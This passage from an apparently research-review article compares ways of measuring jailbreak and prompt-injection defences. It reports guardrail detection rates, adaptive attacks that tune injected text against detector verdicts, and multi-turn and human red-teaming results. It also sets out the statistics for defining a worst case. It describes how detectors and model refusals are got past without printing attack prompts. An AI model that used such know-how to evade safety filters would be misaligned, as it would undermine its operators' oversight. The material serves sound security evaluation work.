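In this study, GuardrailAgent ranks first whether the guardrails are compared by their average detection rate or by their rate on the attack method they handled worst. Its lowest rate was 75.6%, compared with 49.0% for Llama Guard 4, and the other two filters caught none of the encoded prompts. GuardrailAgent also had a higher false positive rate than Llama Guard 4 (1.6% versus 0.1%), but that difference seems unlikely to explain the gap in detection. TAP and PAIR adapted their prompts to the target model, not to any of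 the guardrails.

A separate experiment did adapt prompts to part of GuardrailAgent. Another model reworded each of 1,440 attacks for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the attack no longer resembled anything in the library. Of these, 232 got past the library check, 48 got past the whole input filter, and 20 produced a successful jailbreak. The success rate was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the original wording.

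Adaptation made the attack weaker here. The prompts were reworded only to change their similarity score, without regard to the second check or whether the target model would still comply, so the rewording probably removed what had made many of them work. The result is reassuring about one component, but it doesn't show how GuardrailAgent would fare against an attacker who optimised against its final verdict.

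### An attacker who can see the detector's verdict

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on four detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. These attacks are adaptive but aren't conversations, because the attacker never talks to the model.

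The test used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use software tools. In each round, a language model proposed new injected texts based on earlier attempts. It received the system's response, a numerical rating from another model, and the detector's verdict and confidence score. The search could use up to 800 queries per task. For comparison, Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

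| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The fixed attack had a success rate of zero against PIGuard, so averaging the two attacks would give about 36%, which is far from either result.

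The fixed attack was still of some use as a guide, since it and the adaptive search both ranked PIGuard first among the detectors on Gemini. But it gave the wrong level of risk. With GPT-5 Mini, it couldn't rank the detectors because it failed every time, with or without a detector, while the adaptive search found attack success rates from 49% to 81%.

PIGuard provided better security but reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74.2% with no detector to 39.2%. Protect AI reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion but stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if someone tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

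The attacker in these tests could see the filter's confidence score, which commercial filters don't normally show users. Human attackers had less feedback, and more than 500 of them entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Together they broke all 29 scenarios that were also given to the automated search, which broke 69% of them. Few of their individual attempts worked. In the PromptGuard challenge, 1.0% to 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the target model. The comparison somewhat favors the humans because hundreds of them took part, while the search ran only once per scenario.

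Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but only as a limited part of a defence. This fits the results, because a filter can stop most of the fixed attacks a service receives while barely slowing someone prepared to make a few dozen attempts. Against the four detectors on Gemini, the median successful search took between 21 and 46 queries.

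### Guardrails that follow the conversation

Wang and colleagues tested guardrails that process at most one prompt and its answer, so the guardrails may have failed against X-Teaming only because they were given too little of the conversation. Several 2026 studies tested defences that track earlier turns.

*MT-JailBench* ran CrescendoX, an attack derived from Crescendo, against Neural Barrier Function (NBF), a guardrail that tracks risk from turn to turn. The attack succeeded 84.1% of the time with Llama 3 70B as the target and 81.1% with GPT-4o. These rates don't measure how many attacks NBF stopped, but they show that access to the conversation history is not enough to stop most of them.

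Song and colleagues tested two defences on their fixed dialogues. Both lowered the attack success rate, especially for requests about cyber intrusion, fraud and weapons, but it stayed noticeably above zero on every target model. The dialogues did not change after a block, so an attacker who can adapt would probably succeed more often.

*D-Judge* (2026) compares single-turn filters, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with two detectors that keep a running estimate of risk, one of which is NBF. It tests them on five multi-turn attacks: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-In-The-Door and X-Teaming. It concludes that blocking individual turns after detecting malicious intent is not enough, because a substantial share of attacks still succeed.

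D-Judge's own defence rewrites the target model's answers without changing their meaning, to disrupt the attacker's next step, so it is not strictly a guardrail, in the sense of a filter that allows or blocks. X-Teaming was the most successful of the five attacks against it, with a success rate of 17.0%. The paper attributes this to X-Teaming's message optimiser, which recovers from setbacks better than simpler methods do. The rate is far below those in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two studies are too different to compare directly.

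Other tests of conversation-level detectors replay saved conversations. For example, Yan and colleagues' main dataset was a collection of 30,000 dialogues that adaptive attackers had produced. They paired the attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics so that a detector couldn't succeed merely by recognising a dangerous subject. However, the attackers had adapted to a target model earlier and couldn't react to the detector under test.

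Detection depends heavily on the attack method, even among replayed conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that compares the gradients a prompt produces with a signature taken from known single-turn jailbreaks. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the detector read one turn at a time, its AUC was 0.81 on the human-written conversations from the Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset and 0.50 on successful Crescendo attacks. Averaging the two would give a "multi-turn" score of about 0.66.

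Giving the detector more of the conversation made it worse. With three turns at a time, its AUC on successful Crescendo attacks was between 0.26 and 0.35, so it usually rated them as safer than ordinary users' chats. Crescendo's early messages are harmless on their own, and combining them with the harmful message diluted the little evidence that message contained. The messages were also formal and well structured, without the commands or odd strings of characters that the signature picks up. No threshold would fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would flag an even larger share of ordinary conversations.

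## Models measured in one turn and in many

Several studies test the same language models against single messages and against longer, adaptive attacks, and report the results separately, so a reader can work out what a pooled score would have hidden. These studies test models rather than separate guardrails, and in most of them the only defense is the model's own training.

A guardrail can block an answer but can't make the model more willing to give one, so on a fixed list of attacks, the attack success rate on the bare model is a ceiling for the protected system. An adaptive attacker can exceed that ceiling because the guardrail changes the path of its search. TAP, for instance, did slightly better on GPT-4o with Llama Guard in its loop than without it. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and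 security research, says that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it and that the base model sets the floor for what the whole system can achieve.

The pattern of failures carries over less well from models to guardrails. A model that fails under attack in long conversations may have a guardrail that catches those attacks easily, as Gibbs and colleagues' GPT-4 filter did.

### Human testers against six automated attacks

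By 2024, several research groups had trained models that resisted nearly every automated attack in standard tests. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave four of these defences to experienced human testers. All four were modified versions of Llama 3 8B with no guardrail around them. The testers could chat for as many turns as they liked, and had 240 attack goals from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on three of the defences:

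| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

In the middle row, a goal counts as broken if at least one of the six attacks broke it. Human testers still exceeded that combined figure by 43.4 points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. They broke LAT much more often than RR, although the two look about equally safe against automated attacks.

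The fourth defence was CYGNET, a commercial model from Gray Swan. People broke it on 70.4% of the goals, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues took that 0% from the developers' paper and may have used a different system prompt, so they warn against comparing the two numbers directly.

They are also cautious about the other comparisons. Each human tester had up to 30 minutes per goal, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, while the automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. Human testing also cost far more. Up to three testers could attempt each goal. A second started afresh if the first got only a partial answer, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. The group of testers varied between defences, so differences between testers may explain some of the gap between RR and LAT.

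The checks on human and automated attacks also differed, in a way that probably understates the human testers' results. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm each jailbreak a tester claimed, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had accepted. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o picked out the likely successes and one person checked them.

None of the automated attacks used more than one turn, because the code for Crescendo, the obvious candidate, wasn't public yet. The comparison therefore changes both the attacker and the number of turns. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to keep them short. Ha and colleagues' condensed versions of these conversations worked about as well as the originals, so the human advantage may come mostly from the wording people find when they have half an hour and can see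 the replies.

The testers' successful conversations became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset (MHJ), whose 2,912 user messages guardrail testers now replay. Li and colleagues deleted the models' replies and removed many conversations about biological, chemical and computer security. Their success rates imply about 685 successful conversations on HarmBench alone, but the public version has only 537 in total, so at least a fifth of the successful HarmBench conversations are missing. MHJ therefore measures a guardrail's recall only on attacks that people wrote against a few 2024 defences, and it leaves out many attacks on the most dangerous subjects.

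### Fifteen commercial models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test for Cisco on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model got 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 across all models), in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. The study dates from May 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so it is now mainly useful as an example of how the two results combine.

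The first two columns below are Cisco's. The last two show what happens when a tester pools every item, or averages the two rates with equal weight:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Pooled by item | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 29% | 46% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 29% | 21% |
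| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 44% | 61% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 57% | 46% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 58% | 48% |

The pooled column is based on the assumption that every model faced the same number of multi-turn attacks. This must be nearly right for the two models in the middle of the table, since their published rates both fit a total of 469 attacks, with 344 successes against Gemini 3 Pro and 37 against Nova 2 Lite.

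Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Pro tie at 29%, although multi-turn attacks succeed more than nine times as often on Gemini. The tie comes from the relative sizes of the two test sets. Single-turn prompts make up about 81% of the items, so Nova 2 Lite's worse single-turn result offsets Gemini's much worse multi-turn result. The scores would be equal if multi-turn attacks had 19.6% of the weight, and in Cisco's test they happen to have about 19%. If Cisco had run twice as many multi-turn attacks, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored clearly worse.

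Nova Micro and Nova Lite are the models in the table most vulnerable to single prompts, but multi-turn attacks would work far better against Grok 4.1 Fast. Pooling the two kinds of attack also makes the Nova models look the most vulnerable overall.

Neither single-turn nor multi-turn testing is always harsher. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rises ninefold in the multi-turn test, while the rates against the three Amazon Nova models fall by 26 to 35 percentage points. Nova 2 Lite answered a third of the single-turn prompts, but a tester who ran only multi-turn attacks would have rated it the safest of the 15 models.

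A model's settings also affect its results. With reasoning mode on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. A score that gives only the model's name could refer to either setting.

#### How far to trust the gap

The results don't show that extra turns caused the rise from 2.74% to 24.68%. Conley and Chang present them as comparisons between models and don't claim to have isolated a cause. They don't describe matching the goals of the single-turn prompts to those of the multi-turn attacks, and the categories with the highest success rates differ. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice have the highest single-turn rates, while murder has the highest rate among the better-covered multi-turn categories. A model that filters violence more strictly than swearing could do worse on the single-turn prompts for that reason alone.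 This might explain some of the Nova results, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's testing process without rechecking them.

The multi-turn rate is also hard to interpret because it counts attacks rather than conversations. The 6,986 attacks come from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model with nearly five attacks in each. The roughly 37 successes against Nova 2 Lite could have come from as few as 8 conversations or as many as 37, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from 8% to 38%. Attacks in the same conversation probably succeed or fail together, which would make the true margins of error wider than the published ones.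 Even the usual formula gives a margin of about 3 points for the six models with rates between 11% and 14%, so their order is unreliable.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its blog post about the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring, and says the findings can inform products like its own AI Defense. Cisco may well be right, but the study tested models without guardrails, so it provides no evidence that AI Defense or any other guardrail would stop these attacks.

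#### Cisco's three recommendations

Conley and Chang want developers to publish success rates by attack strategy with every release. They would hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful kinds of single-turn prompt or the three most vulnerable types of content. They also want a review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

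The first proposal would largely solve the pooling problem, but its main evidence is weaker than it looks. For each of five strategies, Conley and Chang report a gap of 80 to 89 points between the most and least vulnerable model, and conclude that a single multi-turn rate can hide important variation. But the models' overall multi-turn rates differ by 80 points, so gaps of about that size would appear even if each model's success rate were the same under all five strategies.

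The relevant figure is how much one model's rate changes between strategies. The average rate across all models varies fairly modestly, from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Individual models could vary much more, and Conley and Chang say even some of the safer ones vary noticeably. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning is highly vulnerable to all five strategies, so averaging its rates across them loses little information.

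The 3-point threshold seems too tight. Conley and Chang chose it because the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate was 2.1 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each kind of prompt makes up only a fraction of them. For a kind with 100 prompts and a 27% success rate, the margin is nearly 9 points, so chance alone could delay a release.

The 15-point rule flags eight of the 15 models. It flags Nova 2 Lite because that model does much better in the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 passes because its fivefold increase is only 9 points, and a model that failed 60% of both tests would also pass. The rule helps find models whose single-turn score is a poor guide to their multi-turn score, but catching unsafe models requires a separate limit on the rates themselves.

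### The same attacks scored after one round and after fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) avoid mismatched prompts by scoring the same runs at different cut-offs. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as summarising paper reviews or answering support tickets, and an attacker controls part of what the model reads. The attack succeeds if the model's output breaks a specific rule, for example by containing another user's password.

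The attacker is also a language model. It gets up to 15 rounds and sees the target's earlier replies and feedback from the scoring program. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five runs per pairing and scenario, for a total of 945. The success rates against each target were:

| Scored after | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
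| 5 rounds | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 rounds | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 rounds | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026 gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, a test that stopped after the first message would have found almost nothing. In the revised data, only 3 of the 108 successful attacks worked in round one, and the totals were still rising at round 15.

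Each round of the benchmark starts a new session, with nothing from earlier rounds in the target's context. Strictly speaking, the attack is therefore adaptive and single-turn, like PAIR, although the subtitle describes the benchmark as multi-turn.

#### Attacker memory and target memory

Retries alone don't explain the increase. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that couldn't, and gave each 15 attempts. The attacker with feedback succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the one without it never succeeded. AutoAdv's results couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries, but feedback clearly mattered here. It helped Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 11 of its 18 runs as the attacker with feedback, much more than GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 2 of 18.

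Another experiment let the target remember the earlier rounds, which made the attack a real conversation. This is close to the missing test, which would keep the attacker and the number of tries the same to see whether turns themselves matter. The conversation helped the defender, with the attack's success rate falling from 57.4% (31 of 54 runs) to 31.5% (17 of 54).

Most of the drop came from one scenario, about extracting tasks from meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 to 1. In the other two scenarios together, they fell from 18 to 16. The attacker's instructions also wrongly described the target as having no memory. When Jain and colleagues rewrote them for a continuing conversation, the success rate was even lower, at 14.8%, but that may only be because the new instructions were poor. Crescendo might still do better against a target with memory.

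Still, an attacker in these scenarios usually did best by starting a new session after each refusal. As with PAIR, a conversation-level guardrail then has only one message to check.

#### Similar totals, different weaknesses

After 15 rounds, the totals for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are too close to tell apart. But in the scenario with another user's password, attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 runs (60%) for Opus and in 1 of 15 (7%) for each of the other two models. In another scenario, the attacker forges new reviewer scores for a paper that should be rejected. Gemini accepted the paper in 8 of 15 runs, and the other two never did.

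The largest gaps among 21 scenarios tend to exaggerate the real differences, because each gap is based on so few runs. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated both scenarios with 60 runs per target. The password attack succeeded 30 times against Opus, 6 times against GPT-5.4 and 3 times against Gemini. The forged scores worked 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. The differences are evidently real, and the first would matter to an operator who keeps passwords in the model's context.

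The attack method is the same throughout, so separate scores for single-turn and multi-turn attacks would not have revealed either weakness. Attack goals can differ as much as attack methods.

Even the order of the totals depends on the scoring rule. The main rule does not count forbidden strings in some places, such as inside a refusal. A broader rule that searches the whole output raises Opus to 15.2% and GPT-5.4 to 10.8%, which reverses their order. Some of the extra hits are harmless because the model only repeats a string that the attacker supplied.

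An improved average can also hide an unchanged weakness. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successes with the forged reviewer scores fell from 13 of 45 runs to none, but the password attack succeeded in 18 of 45 runs both before and after the change.

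#### Replays and added defences

The replay experiment shows how misleading a saved set of attacks can be. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful runs unchanged. The sequences worked 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against the other two models. Transfer between GPT-5.4 and Gemini differed greatly by direction. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114, so a test set collected from attacks on Gemini would make GPT-5.4 look very safe.

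Their open competition comes closest to testing guardrails. Teams wrote software around one fixed model, gpt-oss-20b, that could change its prompts, manage its memory and process its output. Attack success rates ranged from 8.5% to 32.2% across the entries, excluding two whose software often failed, compared with 29.6% for the organisers' basic version. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference to how often attacks succeed.

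The added defences changed the overall level of risk more than they changed which scenarios were risky. Scenarios that were hard for the basic version were mostly hard for the others too, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between its results and the others' average. Safer entries didn't do noticeably worse on ordinary requests. But the results on ordinary requests came from different scenarios, and possibly from different versions of each team's software, so a loss of usefulness may have gone unnoticed.

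### When the first message is enough

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found a different pattern in a much smaller test. An attacking model had up to ten rounds to achieve each of five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Unlike in Jain and colleagues' main test, the target could see the whole conversation. The test covered only the models' own refusals, although the paper's subtitle refers to guardrails.

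Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in round one. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the first message but complied after the attacker presented the request as security training. The other 11 conversations ran for all ten rounds without a jailbreak, and the targets' refusals generally became firmer over the rounds. A one-round test would have given an attack success rate of 20%, and the full test gave 26.7%.

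The contrast with 3 successes out of 108 is striking, but four successes are very few. If they were a random sample, the true share of first-round successes could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of goal and model only once and doesn't treat the results as stable properties of the models.

The attacker was also weak at sustaining an attack over several rounds. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples, and in longer trial runs it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. It also refused three times to write an attack, each time with Gemini as the target. A better attacker might have gained more from rounds two to ten.

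The attack goals also differ. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed gradually over several rounds, which favours a low success rate in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley used ordinary harmful requests, which can succeed immediately with the right excuse. The amount a one-message test misses probably depends on the kind of goal at least as much as on the model.

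### Tests of current models

The newest results often come as one number again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released in November 2026 and reports how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It describes the attacks as both single-turn and multi-turn, and its overview gives one rate per subject, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards:

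| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but the multi-turn rate within each could be higher. For chemical misuse on Gemini 4 Neon, it could be as high as 11.4% if half the attacks are multi-turn and 57% if a tenth are. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the limits are 2.8% and 14%. The real multi-turn rates may be far below these limits and, as the Nova results show, could even be lower than the single-turn rates.

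Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In one set of results covering 26 models, people made 5.7 million attempts, counting each user message as one, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) broke a model. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) broke a model at least once.

Cisco says its public leaderboard likewise ranks models on tests that cover both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but in its own study it argues against relying on a single headline number.

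*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Among four leading models, the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while the testers jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost estimate can put a single prompt and a long adaptive search on the same scale, and if the score is the cost of the cheapest successful attack, adding prompts that fail won't improve it. The estimate still depends on which attacks the testers thought to try.

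## Three ways to define the worst case, and how to estimate them

A tester who has a separate success rate for each attack method can turn them back into one number in three ways:

- The **mean over methods** is the average of the methods' attack success rates.
- The **worst-method rate** is the success rate of the single method that succeeds most often.
- The **any-method rate** is the share of attack goals on which at least one method succeeds.

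Suppose a tester tries three methods on the same ten goals. The first succeeds on goals 1 and 2, the second on goals 3 and 4, and the third on goals 5 and 6. Each method has a success rate of 20%, so the mean and the worst-method rate are both 20%, but the any-method rate is 60%. If all three methods had succeeded only on goals 1 and 2, the any-method rate would be 20%. The success rates by method are the same in both cases, so calculating the any-method rate requires a record of which goals each method achieved.

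### The order of the three measures

Let s(i, j) be 1 if method j succeeds on goal i and 0 if it fails, with n goals and m methods. Method j then has the success rate

aⱼ = (1/n) × Σᵢ s(i, j),

and the three measures are

mean = (1/m) × Σⱼ aⱼ, worst method = maxⱼ aⱼ, any method = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the mean is never above the worst-method rate. Every goal on which the worst method succeeds also counts toward the any-method rate, so the worst-method rate is never above the any-method rate. The any-method rate can't exceed the sum of the methods' rates, because each goal it counts needs at least one method to succeed. In the example, the any-method rate equals that sum, 60%, because no two methods succeed on the same goal.

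Comparing the worst-method rate with the any-method rate requires testing every method on the same goals. Wang and colleagues tested their nine methods on 100 to 1,000 items each, not one shared list, so we can calculate a worst-method rate from their data but not an any-method rate.

Many papers report robustness, the share of attacks or goals that the system withstands (one minus the success rate). The three figures in the example become 80%, 80% and 40%, and their order reverses. "Minimum robustness" could then mean either 80%, the lowest robustness against any one method, or 40%, the share of goals on which the system withstood every method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, recommends the second, which takes the worst attack on each example and then averages over the examples.

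The choice can change which system looks safer. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a way of training language models to resist attacks, sent 40 harmful requests to several hardened models, first in plain form and then through six attack methods. It reports the rate for each of the seven tests and the any-method rate. The mean and worst-method rates below follow from those figures, for versions of the small open model Zephyr-7B:

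| Training method | Mean of the seven tests | Worst method | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, retrained | 17.1% | 55.0% (PAIR) | 67.5% |
| LAT SFT, retrained | 18.6% | 30.0% (PAP and TAP) | 52.5% |
| R2D2 | 21.1% | 65.0% (PAP) | 77.5% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.1% | 5.0% (PAIR) | 7.5% |

PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which was trained against it, but PAP succeeded on 65% of the requests.

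CAT and LAT SFT are effectively tied on the mean, with CAT lower by only 4 successes in 280 tests. LAT SFT has a much lower worst-method rate, by 10 requests out of 40, and a lower any-method rate. These results don't make LAT SFT the better model, because it answered only 31.7% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for CAT.

### Where the any-method rule comes from

The any-method rule comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called the approach "attack bundling" and noted that computer security researchers already commonly chose the strongest attack for each case. Papers at the time often listed a classifier's error rate under each attack, and some also reported the highest rate. Goodfellow showed that even the highest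 rate can be far too low. With 100 images and 100 attacks, if each attack works on only one image and no two work on the same image, the worst-method rate is 1% and the any-method rate is 100%.

Two years later, the rule became the basis of AutoAttack, a widely used test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on each image and counted the image as broken if any of them changed the label. Two of the attacks follow the classifier's gradients and adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores.

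Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and compared each model's robust accuracy, the share of images still labelled correctly under attack, with the figure in its original paper. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack for 48 of the 49. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those.

Most of this reduction came from using better attacks rather than from the any-method rule. For the 46 models in the paper's main table, AutoAttack's result is never more than 2.2 points below that of the strongest single attack. Averaging the four attacks would have made a much larger difference. For one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, the four attacks gave 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%. The mean is 43.0%, the lowest is 20.4%, and AutoAttack's combined figure is 18.5%. The 79.3% came from FAB, which failed on every image the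 classifier had labelled correctly, so testing with FAB alone would have shown no loss of accuracy.

Later work automated the choice of attacks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) build a set one attack at a time, each time adding the attack and number of search steps that break the most additional images per unit of computation. They prove that the resulting set breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible set with the same candidate attacks and total computation. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the set, but the sets also worked well elsewhere. On 45 leading defences, they matched or beat existing attack sets in all but one case, and in 29 cases they found lower robustness than previously reported.

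*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by dropping the fixed limit on how much an attacker may change an image. For each image, it records the smallest change that lets any attack in its pool succeed, then plots robust accuracy against the size of the change. Its attack sets come in three sizes, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. At AutoAttack's usual limits, the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons on models that hadn't been used to build it.

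When Scionis and colleagues varied the fixed limit, using one common measure of the size of a change, 17 of 20 defences on a standard image collection moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. So even for images, the any-method rule gives a ranking only after someone has decided what the attacker is allowed to do.

### What is harder with language

For images, a typical limit lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its full range. Such a change is hard to see, so the correct label stays the same. Checking whether an attack succeeded therefore only requires comparing two labels.

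Text attacks have no agreed limit on how far they may change the original request. *MixAT* defines its text attacks as rephrasings of a request or strings added to the end of it, and sets no such limit. A conversation gives the attacker even more freedom. The set of all possible attacks therefore has no clear boundary, and a measured worst case always refers to a particular list of methods. For attacks without a limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting how large a change the attack needed, rather than its success rate. The nearest equivalent for a guardrail is probably the attacker's effort, as in FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs.

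Judging is harder too, and a different judge can pick out a different worst method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on 50 requests with three judges. With Llama 2 as the target model, the results were:

| Judge | Worst method on Llama 2 | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Translation into low-resource languages | 92% |
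| Trained classifier | PAIR | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring rules | DeepInception | 30% |

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. DeepInception, which wraps a request in fiction, had a success rate of zero under the classifier. The translation attack ranked first under keyword matching but succeeded only 2% of the time when Qwen3 judged the answers. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers this attack drew from another model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

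Chance also matters, because a language model usually varies its answers to the same request, while most image classifiers give the same label every time they see the same image. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times at the software's default level of randomness, keyword matching counted at least one answer as a success for every request, and Qwen3 did so for half of them. Some of those answers were incoherent or off topic, so even the lower figure may be too high.

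More randomness can raise this kind of score without making a typical answer more harmful. In a test of *MixAT* with ten answers per request, a higher temperature hardly changed the average success rate but raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same for plain requests to Llama 2. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the success rate over 49 answers rose.

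AutoAttack has a separate procedure for classifiers with a random component. For each image, Croce and Hein keep the attack that does best on average over five runs, so one lucky run isn't enough to count as fooling the classifier. Anyone testing a language model also has to decide whether to count an attack that succeeds by chance.

Finally, methods often run with very different budgets, and this can determine which one appears to be the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception on Vicuna with an attack that rewords requests. They first gave DeepInception one answer per request and the rewording attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and rewording led by 32 points. They then gave DeepInception five answers and rewording a single search of up to five rounds, and DeepInception led by 50 points.

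### Different methods or more attempts?

The any-method rule makes a bigger difference for language models than it did for AutoAttack's images. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 requests with each of its three published instruction templates for the attacker model. With three rounds per request and Mistral-7B as the target, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, a mean of 59%, but at least one template succeeded on 88%. The templates are three settings of one method rather than three methods, but the combined rate is calculated the same way. Li and colleagues' six automated attacks showed a similar effect against one defence, where their combined success rate was nearly double that of the best single attack.

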